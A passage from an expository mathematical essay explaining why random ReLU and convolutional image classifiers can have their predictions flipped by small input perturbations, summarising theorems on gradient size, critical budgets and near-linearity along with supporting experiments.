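For fully connected networks, the derivatives of each logit scale like $1/\sqrt d$ and the $\ell_q$ norm of the loss gradient scales like $d^{1/q-1/2}$ (their Theorem 4). For $q=1$, the norm that matters for a sign step, this is $\sqrt d$. The loss gradient scales like the logit gradients because it is a weighted sum of them. With ten equally probable classes, its entries are about 95% as large as those of a single logit's gradient.

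The theorem also compares attacks under different norms. An $\ell_p$ budget must grow like $d^{1/p}$ to allow the same typical change per coordinate at every image size. With this scaling, the first-order change in the loss grows like $\sqrt d$ for every $p$, not just for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Theorem 5 covers any feedforward ReLU network that meets the assumptions. The proof replaces the count of paths with a random walk that starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing uniformly at random among the units that feed the current one, until it reaches an input. A unit with $n$ inputs contributes a factor of $1/n$ to the probability of a given path. It contributes the same factor to the variance, because its weight variance of $2/n$ is multiplied by a ½ from the ReLU. The walk always ends at some input, so the probabilities of all the paths sum to 1. The mean squared length of the gradient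 is therefore 1, or 2 with a linear output, for any arrangement of connections and any $d$.

This determines the total but not how it is divided among the inputs. To conclude that each derivative scales like $1/\sqrt d$, the theorem needs a symmetry condition. Each path from an input coordinate through the network gives a list of the number of inputs to each unit along it, and every coordinate must have the same collection of lists. Fully connected networks satisfy this exactly. Convolutional networks satisfy it except near the edges of the image, where a pixel feeds fewer units, and padding that wraps the image around removes this exception. Layers that apply their filters only at every second or third position satisfy it when the layer's size is a multiple of that spacing, called the stride.

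Corollary 6 applies the theorem to any stack of convolutional and fully connected layers. A convolutional unit takes input only from a small patch of the previous layer, and units at different positions share the same weights, called a filter. Weight sharing doesn't prevent the cancellation between paths, because two paths that diverge at the same pixel use different entries of a filter or different filters.

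Consider a 32 by 32 colour image, one convolutional layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and a linear output. Each hidden unit has $3\times3\times3=27$ inputs, each input coordinate feeds $9\times64=576$ hidden units, and the output has $32\times32\times64=65{,}536$ inputs. Ignoring the edges, the variance of one derivative is

$$576\times\frac2{27}\times\frac12\times\frac2{65{,}536}=\frac2{3{,}072},$$

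exactly as in a fully connected network. The first-layer weights have a variance more than 100 times as large as they would in a fully connected layer, but the output layer's very small weights make up for it.

The coin-flip argument holds only partly for convolutional networks. Reversing the signs of a whole filter still gives the exact variance if the network ends in a fully connected layer. But the reversal switches all the units that share the filter at once, so independent coin flips no longer reproduce the gradient's full distribution. Hanin warns that his conclusions, which include bounds on how much the derivatives fluctuate, don't carry over directly to convolutional, residual or recurrent networks.

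### Average pooling and residual connections

Average pooling breaks the rule for the weights, and it makes the gradient smaller. A pooling unit averages $a$ inputs, so each of its weights is exactly $1/a$. Its squared weights are $1/a^2$, whereas a randomly initialised unit with $a$ inputs and a ReLU would contribute $1/a$. Each pooling layer therefore divides the variance of the derivatives by an extra factor of $a$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that with pooling layers of sizes $a_1,\dots,a_n$, averaging over patches that don't overlap, the gradient's Euclidean length scales like

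$$\frac1{\sqrt{a_1a_2\cdots a_n}}.$$

Replacing a stride-2 convolution with an ordinary convolution and a 2 by 2 average pool halves every derivative. Five replacements, enough to reduce a 32 by 32 image to a single position, divide the gradient by 32 and lower the absolute sum from about 63 to about 2. If pooling does all the shrinking at every image size, the absolute sum stops growing with resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say this would make the network completely robust. I think that goes too far, because the sum would be constant but not zero.

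Pooling also reduces the output, which makes flips easier, but it reduces the output less than it reduces the gradient. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they don't cancel when averaged. Even if four neighbouring units were unrelated, the mean square of their average would be about half that of a single unit, while the squared gradient falls to a quarter. Average pooling made trained networks more robust, though less than the theorem suggests, and their gradients were about ten times as large as predicted.

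Residual connections also fall outside the theorems. They add a block's input to its output, which creates paths with a fixed weight of 1 where the theorems require random weights with mean zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to extend to residual networks but don't prove it.

### Why smaller weights don't help

Shrinking the weights reduces the gradient but doesn't make a ReLU network less fragile because, as we saw, rescaling the weights doesn't change the budget needed to flip its prediction. With ten layers of weights and no biases, halving every weight divides both the gradient and the output by 1,024. Making the first layer's weights scale like $1/d$ doesn't help either, for the same reason. The absolute sum then stops growing, but the output shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

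Smaller weights can still make a network look more robust in a test that measures how much an attack raises the cross-entropy loss. The loss may rise less even though every label flips at the same budget as before. Smaller weights also make deep networks hard to train, as the $1/n$ rule did.

### From the average to a typical network

A mean square of $2/d$ limits how large the derivatives usually are, but not how small. A few networks with enormous gradients could account for most of the average while the rest have tiny ones. An attacker needs a large gradient in the network under attack, so the argument needs a lower bound on the gradient that holds with high probability, in addition to the path count.

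Narrow, deep networks really do behave in this lopsided way. Hanin showed that the mean fourth power of a derivative grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden widths, while the mean square stays fixed. Hanin and Nica found the distribution behind this growth. They multiplied the Jacobian by a fixed vector and showed that the squared length of the result is approximately log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is approximately Gaussian. The variance of the logarithm is

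$$\beta=5\sum_j\frac1{n_j}$$

for Gaussian weights. The same calculation, run backwards from the output, applies to the length of the gradient. Its median is $e^{-\beta/4}$ times its root-mean-square value:

| Hidden layers | Width | $\beta$ | Median length relative to root-mean-square | Typical variation in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 99% | a factor of 1.1 either way |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 88% | a factor of 1.4 either way |
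| 50 | 50 | 5 | 29% | a factor of 3 either way |

The path count therefore describes a typical network well when the layers are much wider than the network is deep.

Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gradient's length. They use weights of variance $1/n$, with which each hidden layer halves the variance of the derivatives. With ten hidden layers, the root-mean-square length of the gradient is then 1/32. Their bound guarantees a length of only 1/2,048, but it doesn't depend on $d$, so it is enough when $d$ grows and the depth stays the same.

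Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, which they revised in October 2026, bound every $\ell_p$ norm of the gradient at a fixed non-zero input from both sides. Their networks have $H$ hidden layers of equal width $N$, Gaussian weights, and biases that are either zero or symmetrically distributed. Converted to the weight scale used here, their theorem gives

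$$c\sqrt d\;\le\;\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\;\le\;C\sqrt d$$

with probability at least $1-\exp(-c\min\{d,N/H^2\})$, where $c$ and $C$ are constants that depend on neither the depth nor the width. The theorem doesn't give their values, so it confirms the growth rate but not the figure of 1.13.

The proof first replaces the units' states with coin flips. With high probability, close to half of the units in every layer are on, and deleting the units that are off leaves a product of smaller Gaussian matrices. Conditional on all the layers after the first, the gradient is a Gaussian vector, whose norms are well known. The remaining step is to bound the length of $Z$, which the proof does one layer at a time. It allows a relative error of about $1/H$ per layer, so the errors multiply to at most a constant factor over $H$ layers.

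Keeping the error that small requires a width of at least a constant times $H^2\ln(eH)$. This is probably more than necessary, since the log-normal calculation suggests that the spread is already small when the width is many times the depth.

Dirksen and colleagues also show that the largest derivative exceeds the typical one only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$. For a Gaussian gradient with 3,072 coordinates, that factor is about 3.7, so no small group of pixels accounts for most of the absolute sum. These bounds hold at one input chosen in advance. In wide networks without biases, the largest absolute sum over all inputs is greater by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$.

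## How small a budget is enough to flip the prediction

Recall that, under the linear approximation, the smallest budget that flips the prediction is the output's distance from zero divided by the gradient's absolute sum. We call this the critical budget:

$$\epsilon^*=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_1}.$$

For random ReLU networks, we can find the distribution of this ratio without working out the size of the output separately.

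### Why the gradient's length cancels

In a ReLU network without biases, the output equals the gradient times the input:

$$f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x.$$

The output adds up the same products of weights along active paths as its derivatives with respect to the inputs do, but multiplies each product by the input value $x_i$ at the start of its path.

Now write the gradient as its Euclidean length times a unit vector $u$. The output is $\|\nabla f\|_2\,(u\cdot x)$ and the absolute sum is $\|\nabla f\|_2\,\|u\|_1$, so the length cancels:

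$$\epsilon^*=\frac{|u\cdot x|}{\|u\|_1}.$$

Only the gradient's direction matters, and Bartlett and colleagues show that this direction is uniformly random. This follows from the coin-flip argument, because a Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction.

To first order, the critical budget has the same distribution in a deep random network, whatever its width and depth, as in a single linear unit with Gaussian weights. The gradient's length varies widely in narrow, deep networks, but the output grows and shrinks with it.

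A random direction in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. With 3,072 coordinates, the angle between the gradient and the input is typically within about one degree of 90°. The output depends only on the gradient's small component along the input, but an attacker can use the whole gradient, so a small perturbation is enough to flip the prediction.

### The critical budget

One way to draw a uniformly random direction is to draw a vector $G$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussians and divide it by its length. That length cancels too, leaving $\epsilon^*=|G\cdot x|/\|G\|_1$. If the input has a root-mean-square value of 1, its length is $\sqrt d$, so $G\cdot x$ has the same distribution as $\sqrt d\,Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The denominator is close to its mean of $d\sqrt{2/\pi}$, with a typical deviation of only 1.4% at $d=3072$. Therefore

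$$\epsilon^*\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\frac{|Z|}{\sqrt d}\approx\frac{1.25\,|Z|}{\sqrt d}.$$

The average of $|Z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the average critical budget is simply $1/\sqrt d$. A budget $\epsilon$ flips the prediction if $|Z|<\epsilon\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{flip})\approx2\,\Phi\!\left(\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Bartlett and colleagues don't state these two formulas, but they follow from their lemmas by the calculation above. They also assume that the linear prediction holds over the whole step, which needs a separate proof.

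| Input | $d$ | Budget that flips half of networks | Budget that flips 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 0.030 | 0.088 |
| 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.0022 | 0.0063 |

To convert these budgets into grey levels, suppose that an image's colour values are spread evenly from 0 to 255. Their root-mean-square value is then $255/\sqrt3\approx147$. For the small colour image, the median budget is about 2.2 grey levels and the 95% budget is about 6.5. The common budget of 8 grey levels would flip the predictions of about 98% of networks. Shifting the values to centre them on zero, as is common before training, halves their root-mean-square and so halves the budgets.

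For the large image, the median budget is about a third of a grey level. The smallest change an ordinary image file can store is one grey level, and changing every value by that much would flip about 96% of networks, compared with 24% for the small colour image.

Dark images need smaller steps because their root-mean-square value is lower, but clipping can cancel some of this advantage. For example, a 28 by 28 black-and-white image with a tenth of its pixels white has a root-mean-square value of about 81 grey levels, which gives a median budget of 2.4 grey levels. Clipping blocks about half of the pixel changes, so the attacker needs about 5.

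### Very small and very large flip probabilities

When the budget is small, the flip probability is about $0.64\,\epsilon\sqrt d$, so halving the budget halves the share of networks that flip. Some networks flip even with a very small budget because their output happens to be close to zero.

At the other end, near-certainty costs little. Raising the flip probability from 95% to 99.9% takes a budget only 1.7 times as large. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which covers the gradient step, has the same form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a step whose length relative to the input is at most

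$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

flips the sign and leaves the output at least as far from zero as it was before. Under the linear approximation, such a full reversal takes twice the critical budget. The theorem's constant $c$ grows exponentially with the number of layers, whereas the 1.25 in the formula doesn't depend on depth. Some of this difference comes from the proof technique, but depth also matters in practice, because the linear approximation can fail in very deep networks.

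### More classes, biases and other activations

Flips become easier with more classes. The gap between two chosen outputs is the output of a random ReLU network, so the formula applies unchanged to two classes with one output each. With ten classes, the attacker has to close only the gap between the highest output and the second highest. Given the last hidden layer, the ten outputs are independent Gaussians, and this gap averages 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for two outputs. The average critical budget is therefore about $0.48/\sqrt d$, roughly half the budget for two classes.

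Random biases make the prediction harder to flip because they add a term to the output but leave the typical size of the gradient unchanged. If they contribute as much to the output's variance as the input does, the typical budget needed to flip the prediction of a wide network rises by a factor of about 1.4.

For other activations, the output is not exactly the gradient times the input, so the lengths don't cancel. Bubeck and colleagues instead compare the sizes of the output and the gradient directly for networks with one hidden layer. With an activation $\psi$ and a standard Gaussian variable $X$, the output has variance $\mathbb E[\psi(X)^2]$ and the gradient has mean squared length $\mathbb E[\psi'(X)^2]$. Neither depends on $d$, so the critical budget still shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, with a different constant. For ReLUs both quantities are ½, which agrees with the formula above.

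### Could a cleverer attack need much less?

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that flipping the sign of a random linear function requires a perturbation with Euclidean norm of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$, because the boundary is that far from $x$. No attack can therefore succeed with a much smaller perturbation.

But a deep network isn't linear, so its boundary could bend toward the input somewhere the gradient doesn't indicate, and a search with many steps might find that place. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021) proved in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* that in very wide random networks, such bending reduces the perturbation needed by at most a constant factor and some logarithmic factors. Their bound applies to every perturbation, regardless of the attacker's knowledge of the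 weights or computing time. It covers networks with fully connected and convolutional layers, pooling and skip connections, with or without biases.

The proof relies on the fact that a very wide random network behaves like a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in 1996, in work that *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends to deeper networks. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, gives a proof for fully connected networks of any fixed depth, which runs roughly as follows:

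1. Fix the values in the last hidden layer. The output is then a sum of many independent terms, one for each unit, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian. The same holds jointly for the outputs at several inputs.
2. The covariance between the outputs at two inputs is an average over the units in that layer. It varies from one random network to another, but less and less as the layer widens.
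3. In the limit, the covariance is a fixed number, which one can compute from the covariance one layer earlier.

The second step is the hardest because units in the deeper layers depend on one another. Hanin shows that this dependence is weak enough for the average to converge.

The covariance $K(x,y)=\mathbb E[f(x)f(y)]$ then describes the random function completely. For ReLUs without biases it has a simple formula. If two inputs to a layer have correlation $t$, the correlation after the layer is

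$$\Psi(t)=\frac{\sqrt{1-t^2}+(\pi-\arccos t)\,t}{\pi}.$$

Two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees have a correlation of 0.5, which one ReLU layer raises to 0.61. Since $\Psi(t)$ is never less than $t$, a ReLU layer never lowers the correlation between two inputs, and the outputs at nearby inputs stay close together.

### The proof of the lower bound

De Palma and colleagues find that when two fixed inputs $x$ and $y$ are a distance $r$ apart, the outputs of a fully connected network typically differ by at most a fraction $r/\|x\|_2$ of their typical size. At a distance of 1, with $\|x\|_2=\sqrt d$, this fraction is $1/\sqrt d$.

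That is not enough, because a real attacker sees the weights before choosing the new input and can pick the best point in a whole region. The proof therefore has to bound the largest change anywhere in that region. Dudley's theorem bounds the average of this maximum using the number of small balls needed to cover the region. Points in the same small ball have nearly equal outputs, so they give the attacker little extra choice. The Borell–TIS inequality then shows that the maximum rarely exceeds its average by much.

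The region in the proof is an $\ell_1$ ball, which relatively few small balls can cover. Within this region, the output changes by at most a fraction of order $r(\ln d)^{3/2}/\|x\|_2$ of its typical size. The prediction can flip only if the original output was closer to zero than this largest change. Since the output is Gaussian, the probability of this is proportional to the fraction. This matches the first-order formula, in which the flip probability also starts out proportional to the budget.

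The result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the network gives the same answer at every point within an $\ell_1$ distance of

$$r=\frac{\sqrt\pi\,\delta\,\|x\|_2}{M\big(12\sqrt{\ln4d}+8\ln d\,\sqrt{\ln2d}+2\sqrt\pi\big)}.$$

Here $M$ is 1 for fully connected networks. A perturbation whose entries are at most $\epsilon$ in absolute value has an $\ell_1$ norm of at most $\epsilon d$, so every budget below $r/d$ is safe. When $\|x\|_2=\sqrt d$, this safe budget shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. The budget the sign step needs shrinks at the same rate, so a stronger attack can't improve the exponent of $d$.

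For a small colour image and $\delta=0.5$, the formula guarantees safety only up to a budget of about 0.00007, which is 220 times smaller than the sign step's median of 0.015. For the 224 by 224 image, the gap grows to a factor of about 370. De Palma and colleagues say their constant isn't sharp because neither Dudley's theorem nor their count of the covering balls is sharp. I think the bound settles the scaling but little else.

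For networks with pooling, $M$ is the square root of the ratio of input pixels to positions left before the final fully connected layers. Pooling a 32 by 32 image down to 8 by 8 gives $M=4$, which makes the guarantee four times weaker. This doesn't mean that pooling makes the network more fragile, because a lower bound can be weak even for a robust network, and the calculation for average pooling suggested that pooling makes the network less fragile.

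The same paper gives a much stronger guarantee for a direction chosen without looking at the weights. In a fully connected network, moving 3% of the input's length in such a direction crosses no boundary with probability at least 95%. The 3% figure is the same in every dimension. For the 224 by 224 image, the median sign step is only 0.22% of the input's length.

### How wide is wide enough?

The Gaussian-process argument applies in the limit of infinite width with the input dimension held fixed, but real networks have finite width. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* suggests that finite networks in use may already be very close to this limit. Proving that they are close in the sense the lower bound requires is harder.

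This is difficult because the bound concerns every point in a region, and many convergence results cover only a finite list of inputs. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) compare the two kinds of result in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*. For a list of $n$ inputs and one hidden layer of width $m$, they obtain an error of order $\sqrt{n/m}$ under a condition they verify for polynomial activations. This estimate becomes useless as the list grows to fill a region. Hanin's theorem covers the whole function on any bounded region but gives no convergence rate.

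Proved rates for whole functions can be extremely slow. Among the rates Wiederhold and colleagues compare, the only one that covers ReLUs gives an error of about $m^{-1/(8d-2)}$ for one hidden layer of width $m$ with $d$ inputs. With 3,072 inputs, halving that error would require multiplying the width by about $2^{24{,}574}$. Wiederhold and colleagues prove a faster rate, $m^{-1/2}$, on any closed, bounded region, but only for polynomial activations and one hidden layer.

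For ReLU networks without biases, there is a way to avoid the limit altogether. A perturbation within budget $\epsilon$ can't change the output by more than $\epsilon$ times the largest absolute sum at any input. By the bound of Dirksen and colleagues on that largest sum, every successful attack on a wide network with $H$ hidden layers needs a budget of at least

$$\frac{c\,|Z|}{\sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)}}$$

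for some constant $c$. This limit has no logarithms of the dimension, so for a fixed number of layers it matches the sign step's budget up to a constant.

The theorem still requires very wide layers, with a width of at least a constant times $dH^4\ln^2(eH)$. For a small colour image and three hidden layers, that is about 1.1 million units per layer even if the constant is 1.

Montanari and Wu proved that a gradient step also flips the sign in the infinite-width limit, so the upper and lower bounds apply to the same random functions.

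### Measurements on random residual networks

De Palma and colleagues tested the scaling by attacking random networks with architectures used in practice. Their main example was a small residual network with three blocks of convolutional layers and two outputs. For each image size, they drew 200 networks and attacked each at 10 random inputs. The inputs were three-channel images with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the attacked images had to stay in that range.

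They ran several attacks for each norm, varied the settings, and recorded the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, they used three multi-step attacks, including a version of PGD. The median distances followed the predictions closely once the input had more than about 100 coordinates:

| Norm | Growth of the median distance | Growth relative to the input's norm |
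|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\sqrt d$ | $1/\sqrt d$ |
| $\ell_2$ | constant | $1/\sqrt d$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $1/\sqrt d$ | $1/\sqrt d$ |

The same pattern appeared in a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, a plain convolutional network, and a convolutional network with two average-pooling layers. The pooling result fits the earlier calculation, since a fixed number of pooling layers should change the constant but not the growth rate.

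The residual networks are the most informative case, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had only conjectured that the square-root law extends to them. The lower bound doesn't strictly cover these networks either, because two of their blocks shrink the image by applying filters at every second position, which the theorem doesn't allow. The fully connected network is also far from infinitely wide. The scaling therefore seems to hold well beyond the conditions of the proof.

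These experiments can't confirm the lower bound directly, because an attack can only show that the boundary is at least as close as the perturbation it found. The attacks might all have missed a closer boundary, but that seems unlikely, since several different methods would have to miss it by a margin that grows with dimension. The experiments also didn't test a one-step sign attack. They measured the smallest perturbations a search could find, which shrink at the same rate as the sign step's predicted budget.

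## Why the gradient barely changes over the step

The linear prediction uses only the gradient at the starting point, so it goes wrong if the gradient changes along the way. For a step $u$ in any direction, the error satisfies

$$\big|f(x+u)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot u\big|\;\le\;\|u\|_2\,\max_{\|v\|_2\le\|u\|_2}\|\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\|_2 .$$

In words, the error is at most the step's Euclidean length times the largest change in the gradient within that distance of the input. Bartlett and colleagues use this form. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x+u$, the output changes at a rate equal to the dot product of $u$ with the gradient at each point. This differs from the predicted rate, which uses the gradient at $x$, by at most the length of $u$ times the change in the gradient. Integrating the difference along the line proves the bound. A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches,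 but integrating the rate still gives the total change in output, because the output is continuous and the line crosses only finitely many switching points.

Suppose the output is 0.6 and the gradient has length 0.7. A gradient step of length 1 should lower the output to −0.1. If the gradient changes by at most 0.05 within a distance of 1, the true output lies between −0.15 and −0.05, and the prediction flips. If the gradient can change by 0.2, the true output could be as high as 0.1, so the prediction might not flip.

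### How many units switch

The gradient of a ReLU network changes only when units switch on or off. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit switches when its weighted sum changes sign. The input has length $\sqrt d$, so a step of length 1 turns it by about $1/\sqrt d$ radians, which is about one degree for a small colour image with $d=3072$. The probability that a unit with Gaussian weights switches is this angle divided by 180 degrees. About 0.6% of the units therefore switch for the small image, and about 0.08% for a 224 by 224 colour image.

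About half of the units are on, and the gradient is the sum of their contributions. In high dimension these contributions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their squared lengths add up. If 0.57% of the units switch, the gradient changes by about $\sqrt{0.0057/0.5}\approx11\%$ of its length. For the larger image it changes by about 4%.

This calculation assumes that the step is independent of the weights, but an attacker computes the step from the weights and may switch more units than a random step would. Most proofs therefore bound the change in the gradient at every point in a ball around the input, which covers any step the attacker chooses within it.

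### Shrinking layers and many small steps

Daniely and Schacham avoided part of the problem by using gradient flow, the limit of many tiny gradient steps, which recomputes the gradient continually. If the output is positive, the path always moves opposite to the current gradient, and the output falls at a rate equal to the gradient's length. The gradient can therefore change direction along the way, as long as it doesn't become short.

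With high probability, gradient flow provably flips the sign of a random ReLU network's output after travelling a distance of $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires a fixed depth and layers that shrink quickly, with the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's tending to zero as the dimension grows.

The proof relies on a property of wide, short matrices. A matrix is $c$-surjective if it maps the unit ball onto a set that contains the ball of radius $c$. A random matrix with far more columns than rows is $c$-surjective for some constant $c$, and remains so even if we delete a large fixed share of its columns. A ReLU that is off has the same effect as deleting a column from the next layer's matrix. The gradient is the product of $t$ of these thinned matrices, so it is $c^t$-surjective. Since the gradient is a single row, its length is at least $c^t$.

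We still need to show that enough units stay on. With inputs of length $\sqrt d$, the path has length of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$. No layer stretches distances by more than a constant factor, so the vector of weighted sums in each layer also moves by at most order $\sqrt{\ln d}$. For a unit whose sum was at least $c$ to turn off, its sum must fall by at least $c$, which contributes at least $c^2$ to the squared movement. So at most order $\ln d$ such units can turn off, which is a negligible share if every layer has many more than $\ln d$ units.

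Daniely and Schacham also ran gradient descent on trained networks with 100 neurons in every hidden layer, which classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They scaled the images to length 28 and found adversarial examples for most of them at a distance of a few units. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they were trained and their hidden layers didn't shrink. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the shrinking condition was unnecessary.

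Their proof does not cover the single-step case. A gradient can change direction while keeping its length, and a straight step then soon stops lowering the output.

### One hidden layer, one step

Bubeck and colleagues proved that one gradient step is enough for a network with a single hidden layer, including layers much wider than the input. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^k a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x),$$

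with $k$ hidden units, an activation $\psi$, Gaussian weights $w_j$ of variance $1/d$, and output weights $a_j$ that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. They note that Gaussian output weights and biases need only small changes to the argument.

For an input of length $\sqrt d$, the output and the gradient's length are both of order 1, as we saw when comparing their sizes. A step of length about 1 should therefore flip the sign. Whether the gradient stays nearly constant over that distance depends on the second derivatives. If $\psi$ is smooth, the second derivative of the output in the direction of a unit vector $v$ is

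$$\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^k a_j\,\psi''(w_j\cdot x)\,(w_j\cdot v)^2 .$$

Each $(w_j\cdot v)^2$ is about $1/d$. Because the signs $a_j$ are random, most of the sum cancels, leaving a total that is typically of order $\sqrt k/d$. The factor $1/\sqrt k$ reduces this to order $1/d$.

The second derivative has that size in a direction chosen in advance, but it is larger in the worst direction. A sphere in $d$ dimensions has roughly $e^{cd}$ clearly different directions, for some constant $c$, and the largest of $e^{cd}$ Gaussian variables exceeds a typical one by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. The largest second derivative is therefore of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, when the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input.

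Over a distance $R$, the gradient can then change by at most about $R/\sqrt d$. This is small compared with the gradient's length unless $R$ is close to $\sqrt d$, the length of the input. Bubeck and colleagues call distances of order $\sqrt d$ macroscopic and shorter ones mesoscopic. The function is almost linear at the mesoscopic scale, though it may be very complicated at the macroscopic scale. The attacker needs to move the input a distance of about 1. The almost linear region extends to some fraction of $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for the small colour image and 388 for the larger one, and its size grows with the dimension.

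### From one point to a whole ball

To make this rigorous, Bubeck and colleagues fix a step $\delta$ of length at most $R$ and a unit vector $v$, and study

$$\Phi(v,\delta)=\big(\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+\delta)\big)\cdot v .$$

The length of the change in the gradient is the largest value of $\Phi$ over all $v$. For one fixed pair $(v,\delta)$, $\Phi$ is a sum of independent random terms, so Bernstein's inequality bounds its deviation from its mean. In a wide network, $\Phi$ is then at most of order $R\sqrt{\ln(1/\gamma)}/d$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$.

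There are infinitely many pairs, so the next step is to choose a finite grid such that every pair is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a grid point. (This $\varepsilon$ is the grid's spacing, not the attack's budget.) About $(10R/\varepsilon)^{2d}$ points are enough. For the bound to hold at all of them, the allowed probability of failure at each point must be divided by the number of points. This replaces $\ln(1/\gamma)$ with roughly $2d\ln(10R/\varepsilon)$, so the bound grows from order $R/d$ to order $R/\sqrt d$ times a logarithmic factor.

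Finally, the bound has to extend from the grid points to the points between them. For smooth activations, $\Phi$ changes by at most about $RL\sqrt k$ times the distance moved, where $L$ limits how fast the activation's slope can change. A spacing of $\varepsilon=1/k$ makes this last error small. The result is that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+\delta)\|_2\;\le\;20RL\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(Rk/\gamma)}{d}}+\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\sqrt k}\right)$$

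for every step $\delta$ of length at most $R$.

Both width limits in their Theorem 1 come from this bound. The second term is small only if $k$ is large enough, because a single unit can contribute about $1/\sqrt k$ to the second derivative in the direction of its own weights. The theorem requires $k\ge C_1\ln^3(1/\gamma)$, a lower limit that doesn't depend on the dimension. The first term contains $\ln k$ because a wider network needs a finer grid. This term is small only if $\ln k$ is much smaller than $d$, so the width can grow almost exponentially with the dimension, but no faster.

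Bubeck and colleagues thought that a better estimate of how fast $\Phi$ varies might remove the upper limit on width for smooth activations, and Montanari and Wu later proved a version of the result without it. The limit therefore need not mean that extremely wide networks are more robust.

The constants in the proof are large. For an activation close to a ReLU and a 5% chance of failure, the proof uses a step of length about 157, nearly three times the length of an input with 3,072 coordinates. The theorem is informative only in much higher dimensions.

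### Why ReLUs need separate treatment

The last part of the grid argument fails for ReLUs. A unit may switch between a point and its nearest grid point, which makes the gradient jump, and a finer grid doesn't remove these jumps.

Bubeck and colleagues handle this at a third scale, which they call microscopic, by counting the units that switch instead of bounding how fast the gradient varies. They draw a ball with a radius of order $k^{-4}$ around each grid point. A given unit has a very small chance of switching anywhere in such a ball. The grid has so many points that a few units will switch in some of the balls, but with high probability at most $4d$ units switch in any one ball. These units can change the gradient by at most about $\sqrt{d/k}$, up to a logarithmic factor, which is negligible if the hidden layer is much wider than the input.

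For narrower layers the $4d$ units could be the entire layer, so the proof uses a refinement of Daniely and Schacham's argument:

1. At most $2k/\ln^3 d$ units have a weighted sum within $1/\ln^3 d$ of zero. The proof allows all of them to switch.
2. Every other unit can switch only if its sum moves by more than $1/\ln^3 d$. The weight matrix doesn't stretch a short step enough to move many sums that far.
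3. In total, at most $300k/\ln^3 d$ units switch. Even the worst set of that size changes the gradient by at most $60/\ln d$.

In the first version of the paper, Bubeck and colleagues used only the argument for wide layers and left out widths close to $d$. The final version covers those widths.

Theorem 2, the result for ReLUs, requires the width $k$ to be at least $C_1\ln^6(d)\ln(1/\gamma)$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and to satisfy $C_3\ln^4(k)\ln(1/\gamma)\le d/\ln d$. The second condition lets the width grow roughly like $e^{d^{0.24}}$. If we set the constants and $\ln(1/\gamma)$ to 1, a network with 3,072 inputs would need more than 268,000 hidden units to meet the first condition and fewer than about 80 to meet the second. No width meets both until the input dimension reaches around 800,000.

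### Experiments with up to six hidden layers

In simulations, the effect appears in far smaller networks than the theorems need. Bubeck and colleagues extended the simulations described earlier to networks with up to six hidden layers of equal width, at input dimensions from 10 to 500. For each architecture, they drew 100 networks and attacked each one at 100 random inputs. They recorded the smallest multiple of the gradient, up to 20, that flipped the prediction.

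Like the networks with one hidden layer, the deeper ones reached a success rate of 100%, but networks with more hidden layers needed a larger width and input dimension to reach it. At each depth, the average successful multiple and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as the width and dimension grew.

These results support the theorems' conclusion more directly than they support the explanation for it. The search tried many step sizes along the gradient, so it shows that some single step works, though not necessarily one of the predicted size. It also didn't measure how much the gradient changed over the step.

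### One direction that works for most inputs

Bubeck and colleagues remark that, for ReLUs, they could have replaced the gradient with the vector

$$p=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^k a_jw_j,$$

which doesn't depend on the input. (They leave out the factor $1/\sqrt k$, which affects only the length.) An attacker could compute this vector once and use it on nearly every input, adding it when the output is negative and subtracting it when the output is positive. They connect this to the universal perturbations that other researchers had found in trained networks, where one fixed pattern changes the predictions for many images.

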